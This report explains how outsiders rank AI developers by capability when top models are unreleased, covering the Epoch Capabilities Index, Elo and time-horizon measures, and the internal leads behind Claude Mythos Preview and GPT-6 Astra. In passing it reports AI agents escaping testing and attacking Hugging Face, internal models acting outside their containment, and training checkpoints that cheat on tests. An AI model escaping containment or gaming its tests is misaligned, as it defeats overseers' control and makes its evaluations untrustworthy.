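# Ranking AI developers by capability when their best models are unreleased

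## What is being ranked and what outsiders can see

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Researchers, investors and officials rank these developers by the capability of their models, usually by testing the released ones. As of December 2026, at least OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they have not released, so the ranking that outsiders can measure may be wrong.

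A developer here is an organisation that trains its own large AI models. A company that builds products on somebody else's model does not count.

### How a model comes to exist before the public sees it

Making a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor, and regards most other methods in the field as ways to harness the intelligence that results. One of those methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, including refining a model for particular tasks and letting it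 spend more computing power on each answer. More computing power in pretraining still helps.

While training a model, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, and tests them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, employees work with it while the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. Customers get access only at the third stage, external deployment. A model can therefore spend a long time writing code inside the company before anyone outside can use it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the usual wait at months, and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information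 you get*.

### Released, restricted and internal models

A released model is one that the general public or any paying customer can use. A restricted model is one that only selected outside partners can use. An internal model is one that people use or test only inside the company that trained it.

Two categories of access can apply to the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

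Anthropic described how its safeguards work when it launched an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Separate AI systems watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and when they find one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most users would never notice. But when Anthropic ran cyberattack tests on Fable 5 with such requests blocked outright, Fable made no progress, while the company was advertising Mythos 5 as the world's strongest model at cybersecurity. Ranking developers in that field by testing released models would have measured Anthropic's safeguards rather than its cybersecurity capability.

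A model's category can also change quickly. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its coming model Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. Astra had clearly existed for some time by then, since OpenAI was revising an earlier assessment of it. It went on sale within days. Developers can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it.

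### Four meanings of "ahead"

The public ranking orders developers by their best released model, and the hidden ranking orders them by their best model, released or not. Someone who asks "who is ahead?" may mean either ranking, or may want to know who leads in a single field, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, or who is improving fastest.

The answers can all differ. Suppose somebody could score every model belonging to two invented developers, Alder and Birch, on one scale, where higher is better.

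| | Alder, a year ago | Alder, now | Birch, a year ago | Birch, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | 151 | 160 | 145 | 157 |
| Best model of any kind | 152 | 164 | 158 | 168 |
| Mathematics problems solved by any model, out of 50 | 22 | 40 | 20 | 31 |

Alder leads Birch 160 to 157 in the public ranking but trails 164 to 168 in the hidden one. Alder is still well ahead in mathematics, perhaps because it trained one model almost entirely for that.

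Ranking the companies by speed of progress is harder, because the order depends on whether one counts unreleased models. Over the year, Birch's best released model improved by 12 points and Alder's by 9. Among all models, including unreleased ones, Alder's best improved by 12 points and Birch's by 10. The order differs because the gap between each company's best model and its best released model changed. Birch's gap shrank from 13 points to 11, so 2 of the 12 points the public saw were progress made before the year began. Alder's gap grew from 1 point to 4, so the public did not see 3 points of its progress that year. An outsider with only the public scores would conclude that Birch is behind and catching up, although Birch's best model is ahead and Alder is closing the gap.

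Even among released models, a model's rank can depend on the field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) of 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the domains where the strongest models matter most. That choice is defensible, but a different selection might well have produced a different winner.

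Developers advertise strengths in different fields. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports Anthropic's claim that the 5.2 models beat competitors on coding benchmarks, while OpenAI has made headlines with mathematical proofs. In cybersecurity, Anthropic cited an unnamed security company's finding that the other leading models it tested had all missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. OpenAI had released its own cybersecurity model days earlier.

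The public lead changes often. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* traced it from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic in well under a year, with OpenAI closing in again. The hidden order did not necessarily change each time, because companies release at different times and whichever released last tends to look best.

### Which internal model is the best one?

The hidden ranking depends on each developer having one best model, but it is often hard to say which model that would be, even for someone inside the company.

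Developers train many models that they never mean to sell. Anthropic told Axios that this is standard practice in its research, and that one such model is Model 2, which its staff use heavily for coding and generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The blogger thezvi guesses in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 a full set of general skills, given its purpose. If so, Model 2 could be the best model in the world for Anthropic's engineers but unremarkable for a lawyer. Similarly, in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 while holding back a different model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That result did not show that the unreleased model was better than GPT-5 at anything else.

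Other internal models are unfinished. A checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning may solve harder problems than anything on sale but still ignore instructions or cheat on its tests. Whether the developer "has" such a model depends on why someone is asking. It counts for somebody worried about an accident inside the laboratory, but an investor waiting for next quarter's product might reasonably ignore it.

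Results also depend on how much computing power a developer uses to run its model. A company can run a thousand copies on one problem for days, which few customers could afford, and the result may look like the work of a better model when it is partly due to the extra computing power. A case in Forlini's report shows how hard it is to separate a model's ability from the computing power behind it. A team of 1,000 agents (copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision) running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude, which Anthropic never released, had needed 11 days, almost nine times as long. Some of that gain may be due to the way Anthropic organised the agents. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that an unreleased model must be stronger than a released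 one, since internal models also go out of date.

Calling a model "best" requires stating the tasks and, ideally, the budget. Without them, two people can agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about the hidden ranking.

### Who needs the hidden ranking

Customers mostly don't need to know how unreleased models rank, because they can only buy what is for sale. In the spring, Axios described the risk for businesses as spending millions of dollars on a model that is outdated by the end of the quarter. A good public ranking helps them avoid this, though some early information about upcoming models would help more.

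Governments have a stronger interest in getting the order right, because a mistake may send their inspectors and security help to the wrong company. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack and biological weapons design, appear first in internal models. It also argued that a foreign power trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal an internal model, since a released one would already be months old. Governments can also find it hard to get the facts by asking companies. In September 2026, US Representative Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that its reply to an earlier letter had not addressed how often its internally deployed models had acted outside the computing environments meant to contain them.

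People who plan for AI safety need to know which developers a slowdown would bind. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was delaying Astra and Anthropic was not slowing down broadly, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic's failure to commit to a pause would most likely make it the first to reach AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That prediction depends on Anthropic having been at or near the lead. If OpenAI's internal models were far ahead at the time, Anthropic was only catching up. Planners can also lose time if they don't know what a company has developed internally. AI Frontiers proposed using the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its release as a buffer, in which defenders could find and patch weaknesses, but they can do this only if they know the buffer has begun.

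Forecasters who look only at released models systematically underestimate what AI can do. AI Frontiers quoted an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that the length of software task an AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if internal models are seven months ahead of released ones, these forecasters would put the longest task AI can complete at about half its true length.

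Rivals also care where a developer stands. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A developer that wrongly believes it is behind may cut its safety testing short to catch up, while one that wrongly believes it is ahead may agree to a pause it would otherwise have refused, and that pause might benefit everyone else.

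### The position in December 2026

Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two released models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Hong tried both models on Epoch's own work, and neither met the group's standard for an employee. Kan and colleagues say Google's Gemini 4 Neon is an impressive improvement but still overrated.

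OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models that are stronger than their released ones, and both have shown some of what those models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model has helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that insiders describe the gap between the two companies' released and unreleased models as large. Mills was writing about those two companies, so Google's place in a ranking of unreleased models is less clear, and the order of OpenAI and Anthropic is also uncertain.

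Outsiders have these kinds of evidence to work with:

- Benchmark scores, which anybody with access to a model can check, and which mostly cover released models.
- System cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers usually publish at release; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covered a restricted model.
- Risk reports, which developers publish periodically and which may cover internal models, as Anthropic's did with Model 2 in August 2026.
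- Measurements from inside, such as OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text.
- Papers, proofs and demonstrations that a developer credits to an unreleased model.
- Findings by outside evaluators whom a developer lets in; OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
- Leaks, like the one in March 2026 through which Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos, after which Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model.
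- Accounts from employees, usually anonymous.
- Companies' answers to legislators, and the questions they leave unanswered.
- Silence, where a developer that used to publish a certain kind of result stops doing so.
- Computing power, staff and money, which limit what a developer could have built.

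## Ranking released models on a common scale

Any estimate of the hidden ranking starts from the public one, because outsiders can test released models freely. Even the public ranking takes some statistics to build, because no single benchmark covers every model. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to 100% and further progress no longer shows. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, so OpenAI's next model can hardly score higher on either. A ranking that covers more than a year or two therefore has to combine many benchmarks.

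### How the ECI turns test results into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this joining. By mid-2026 it combined more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models, Epoch AI reported. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from developers and from the benchmarks' makers. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula equivalent to this one:

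score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's steepness. The logistic curve σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a stronger model should score more.

The best released models from Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, stand at 160 and 157. On a benchmark with a = 0.15 and D = 155, a(C − D) for Alder is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and σ(0.75) is about 68%. For Birch it is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, which gives about 57%. If the benchmark has 200 questions, Alder's model should get about 21 more right, which is enough to notice. On an easier benchmark with D = 130, the expected scores are about 99% and 98%. The difference is about one question in 200, and luck could easily reverse it.

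Real benchmarks vary widely in steepness. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's steepness is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both near 145, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why a benchmark cannot easily be both precise and wide-ranging. Questions of similar difficulty measure precisely over a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but measure less precisely because there are only a few at each level. Writing more questions helps in either case.

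Models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X was tested only on benchmark P and model Y only on benchmark Q, and each scored 50%. Model Z was tested on both and scored 50% on P and 32% on Q. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.15, Q must be about 5 points harder than P, so Y is about 5 points stronger than X.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses at once. Because test scores are noisy, it calculates a range of plausible values for each (a Bayesian fit). A model's published ECI is the average over its range, and the 90% interval leaves out the top and bottom 5%. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores closer to 0% or 100% carry little information. Unreleased models rarely qualify. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician and an early version of Claude Mythos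 Preview in its data, but gives neither an ECI.

Epoch sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Those two scores have no error range, and every other model's range describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that some of its safety researchers helped write it. Google DeepMind is one of the developers in the ranking, but Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes its code. Anthropic calculates an in-house version, the AECI, which it also applies to unreleased models.

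### The top of the index

The leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI published the scores in the table, which are from the index as it stood on September 1, 2026. The table gives the two best models from Anthropic, the two best from OpenAI, and the best from both Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
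| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 24 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 16 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | August 13 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points, with an error range of about 3 points on each side. In an earlier version of the index, from the summer, OpenAI led, with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds results, which changes old scores slightly, and here the change was enough to reverse the order. Google and Moonshot were clearly further back, but Google's entry is from Flash, its line of smaller models, so the table may understate what Google could have released.

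Newer models soon took the lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November, the top two were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong. The best score on the index has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's page on an older model, *Claude Opus 4.5*. That page also puts Opus 4.5 at 152, against 150 in the September data. This two-point difference is as large as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, so it is risky to compare scores from different versions of the index.

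### Votes between pairs of answers

A different kind of scale needs no answer key. A judge sees two models' responses to the same request and picks the better one. On the website Arena, visitors do the judging. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength R and assumes that

probability that A beats B = σ(k(R_A − R_B))

where k only sets the size of the units. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, classes this as a paired-comparison system, separate from item response theory. The formula has the same shape as the ECI's, though, with an opponent's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Leaderboards usually report the strengths in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one.

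One recent leaderboard of this kind, AA-3D, compares models on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable's score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval of 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,202, which is too close to Sonnet's score to rank the two. On the usual Elo scale, Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet means it should win about 60% of their contests. The intervals for Fable and Sonnet do not overlap, so this lead is statistically firmer than any gap among the top four models in the ECI table, though it covers only one narrow skill.

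Votes never saturate, since a stronger model can always beat the current best. But judges may prefer a friendly or well-laid-out answer to a correct one, and they may be unable to check a long proof. Epoch AI explains that the ECI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Time horizons

METR, an independent evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

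For someone who needs reliable work, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon because it is stricter. As of November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a 50% horizon of just under an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but they take a lot of work to measure. Testing a model that can do a day's work requires tasks that take people longer than a day, with human completion times for comparison. Having only a few such tasks leaves a wide margin of error at the top of the scale, where the leading developers are.

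The two scales are roughly convertible. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, Alder's 3-point lead over Birch means its model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. Both scales also show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves on four measures of capability. The ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed faster growth after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

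### Where the orders disagree

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 competed directly in September 2026, and the winner depends on the measure.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, all benchmarks (Lee) | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, mathematics only (Lee) | 170 | below 170 |
| ECI, software engineering only (Lee) | 164 | 167 |
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes its own combined score, scored OpenAI's Astra and Fable 5.1 equally in September. It found that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a ranking with a fixed budget could favour OpenAI even where the scores are equal.

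The weakness in software engineering looks real. Kan and colleagues found it again in November in Astra's successor, using a different set of tasks. The overall ranking is less certain, because it depends on how many mathematics and coding benchmarks go into the average.

Some disagreements come from how a test is run. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, with the standard harness (the software that presents the tasks to the model and passes back its answers) and 99.9% with a provider-specific adapter. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher score. With the steepness of 0.15 from the earlier example, 62.7% would place a model about 3 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.9% would place it 46 points above, a gap larger than any plausible difference between two rivals.

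Anthropic's safeguards also make scores harder to compare. When Fable 5 declined a request, the tester could count a failure or let the weaker Opus 4.8 try instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 declined roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. If Opus 4.8 solved half of those, letting it try would raise the share of tasks solved by 4 percentage points.

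### From points to months

People who compare developers usually want to know how many months one is behind another. Dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress gives a quick estimate. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's September data, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a one-point gain takes about 26 days, so Alder's 3-point lead is about two and a half months. Extrapolating the trend to early December 2026 gives a top score of about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. The actual top score of 173 is high but within that range.

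The other method is to look up when the leaders passed a given level. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 in August 2026. The first model in the same data to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so Google was a little over five months behind. Dividing Google's 5.4-point gap by the growth rate gives about four and a half months. The two estimates differ because progress jumps when a developer releases a model, and the trend line smooths out those jumps.

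Epoch AI used a more careful version of the second method to compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and searched backwards for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates was that day's gap. To test for significance, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and refitted the index to each one. If the open model beat the old leader in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

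By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. They trailed by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. When Epoch required the open model's ECI to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

The choice of rule changes how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears to be. This open-weight model came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6 in the data Epoch used. Under the strict rule, it had matched only the leaders from before November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so it was five months behind. If it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the refits, however, the lenient rule would move the date forward to December 11, when OpenAI released its next leading model, and the gap would shrink to a little over four months. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives almost seven months, which is closer to the strict result. The four-month figure is best read as the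 shortest gap that the noise in the scores allows.

Measuring each benchmark separately can give a longer gap. This method counts the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, to when an open model does. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such crossings, open models in 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. Both of Epoch's results fall within the range for public benchmarks.

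The difference most likely arises because developers of open models tune them to public tests or fail to remove the published questions from the training data. Hosting problems may also contribute, because people who run private benchmarks often test Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised the scores of closed models. Still, if tuning explains even half of the difference, a ranking based on public tests overrates the developers that tune the most. This matters most for comparisons between American and Chinese developers and probably less for comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic, although nobody has shown that these two tune equally.

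### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The longest leads since then were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts even a tiny increase in score as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be noise. It also determines past leaders from today's scores, so they may not be the models people thought were ahead at the time.

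Developers lead for longer than models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. In the September data, OpenAI led from September 2024 until March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI regained the lead within about three weeks, with o3, and kept it for seven months. Google took it again with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later to GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI then led for six months until Fable 5 narrowly passed it, though whether Fable 5 leads depends on the version of the index.

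Google's short leads are a reason to doubt the public ranking. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, which is too little time to train and test such a model from scratch, so it must have already existed in some form when Gemini 3 Pro was released. Unless Google also had a better unreleased model, OpenAI may never have been behind.

### Objections to the scale

One complaint about the ECI is that its points have no natural unit. If Epoch doubled every C and D and halved every a, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch agrees that a single value means nothing by itself but argues that differences between values are meaningful, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true within the formula, because a 10-point rise always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor (about 4.5 when a is 0.15). The two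 rises may still differ in how useful they are or how hard they are to achieve. The ECI can rank models without a natural unit, and converting points to months requires only a steady trend, but the ECI can't show that one model is twice as capable as another.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Developers decide which results to publish, and may test many private variants of a model and report only the best. Epoch replies that it also runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards, which report a model's score even when it is unflattering. This reduces the bias in individual scores, but it cannot correct for which subjects the benchmarks cover. The measures that showed faster progress with reasoning models mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure in Epoch's study of acceleration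 showed no speed-up. It was based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress in work that is hard to check automatically may well be slower than 14 points a year.

One number may not be enough to describe a model. *Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations based on an explicit theory of capability, argues that people use large composite benchmarks without saying how each question relates to the ability they want to measure. It adds that AI models are sensitive to small changes in a test, which breaks assumptions borrowed from the testing of people. The best reply is that statistical models of this family make good predictions. One version, which gives each AI model several abilities instead of one, predicted scores on 112 unseen benchmark tasks to within 7 percentage points on average, after seeing the answers to only 16 questions. Scores on different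 benchmarks have a lot in common. A single number works worst for specialised models, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised one may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch concedes that its index overestimates models that developers have optimised for particular benchmarks, and it has no full solution to this problem. Private benchmarks help, but somebody has to write them, keep them secret and replace them once models saturate them. Even then, developers can train on similar tasks without seeing the questions.

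## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Even a perfect scale for released models would leave out what each developer has built since its last launch. How much it leaves out depends mainly on the internal lead, the time between a developer first having a given level of capability and releasing a model at that level. If Alder had its first model with a score of 160 on March 1 and released one with that score on June 1, its internal lead at that level was three months. Giving selected partners access in April would not have ended the lead, because a restricted model still counts as unreleased.

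The definition refers to a level rather than a model because companies rename, shrink and replace models before launch. The released model may be a successor to the one that first reached the level. A developer's lead can also vary by field, such as being short in coding and long in cybersecurity.

### Two intervals that resemble the internal lead

People often estimate a developer's internal lead by the time between the end of training and release. The seven months usually given for GPT-4 run from the end of pretraining. OpenAI still had to teach the model to follow instructions, so it was probably weaker at the start of those seven months than at release, and the internal lead was probably shorter. With newer models, this method can understate the lead, because a checkpoint may outperform every released model before training ends.

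Safety testing usually accounts for part of the time a model stays unreleased. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). A company may also hold a model back because it costs too much to run or because no rival has put pressure on the company to release it.

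### Estimates of the lead

The best-explained estimate is that unreleased models run 2.5 months ahead of released ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached it in 2026 by asking how many months early a crystal ball would have to show a safety researcher what they would otherwise learn later, to be as useful as a job inside a leading AI company. The author judged the answer to be 2.5 months, and company staff the author asked gave a similar median answer.

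That figure covers everything an employee learns, including safety methods and how far to trust management, so it doesn't measure only the internal lead. An employee also sees the secrets of only one company. The author already hears a good deal of gossip, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from the job. On capabilities alone, Redwood thinks insiders now learn little much earlier than the public, because companies release models soon after they finish training and testing them. It contrasts this with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The project behind o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released the model. The early version may have been far weaker than o1, so ten months is better read as an upper limit on OpenAI's internal lead that November.

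Some people in online forums assume that unreleased models are about six months ahead of released ones. One commenter who assumed this acknowledged that it makes it hard to explain why OpenAI's staff would find Anthropic's public coding tool useful. Another replied that internal models are sometimes several months ahead in one capability, such as olympiad mathematics, without being six months ahead in general. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the lead.

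On September 5, 2026, two days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes the remark in *Living One Model Ahead* as a sign of what a developer gains by using its best model first. The six months refer to product plans and don't directly measure how long OpenAI had had Astra. Sottiaux also had an obvious reason to praise a new product. Still, the remark makes little sense unless staff had used Astra long enough to change what they could build.

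In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly release models that substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture.

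These proportions are weak evidence about the whole profession. The interviewers invited 182 people and recruited partly from those who had written about self-improving AI. The participants' reasons are more useful because anyone can check them against what companies have done since.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. A draft announcement leaked on March 26. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers already had early access by then. The draft said that Anthropic had finished training the model, but that it was expensive to run and not ready for general release. It proposed starting with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software against hackers.

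On April 7, Anthropic published the system card and announced restricted access. It released Fable 5, its first public model of this class, on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Measured from February 24 to June 9, Anthropic's internal lead was 105 days, or about three and a half months. Of those days, 42 fell before the April announcement and 63 after it. The true lead could be somewhat longer if a checkpoint had reached the same level before February 24, or shorter if the early version was weaker than the model Anthropic described in April. Because of the leak, outsiders did not know about the model for only the first 30 days. An internal lead can therefore be long without being secret, and a careful observer could have corrected the public ranking for most of this one.

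In biology and cybersecurity, the lead continued after June 9 because Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 still kept ordinary customers from buying the capabilities the company had been using since the winter.

### GPT-6 Astra

It is unclear when work on Astra began. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but OpenAI did not identify the model as Astra. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after the incident, so the model was certainly in training by July 20.

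OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on August 1, 2026, presents solutions to or major progress on ten long-standing problems. In *OpenAI确认下一代模型Astra存在*, the Chinese financial journalist 潘 writes that an OpenAI researcher confirmed that Astra, the company's next-generation model, had produced the proofs. 潘 also relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive had shown the model to officials in Washington that week.

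Less than a week later, OpenAI slowed Astra's release. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its latest tests, it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

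OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the release date as September 3. Two days earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), a spokesperson said that the pause after the Hugging Face attack and the extra safety work had caused a delay of "a certain number of weeks".

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First date inside the company | February 24 (staff use) | by July 20 (in training) |
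| Public learns what it can do | March 26 (leak) | August 1 (ten proofs) |
| General release at this level | June 9 (as Fable 5) | September 3 |
| Internal lead | about 105 days | 33 days or more |

The 33-day figure counts from the ten proofs, the first firm evidence that Astra was far above OpenAI's released models in at least one field. Counting from July 20 gives 45 days, though the model was still in training then and may not yet have been as good as the released version. If the model that disproved the conjecture in May was already at Astra's level, the lead was between three and four months, similar to Anthropic's. So the lead could have been anywhere from one to four months, even though the public record for this case is unusually full.

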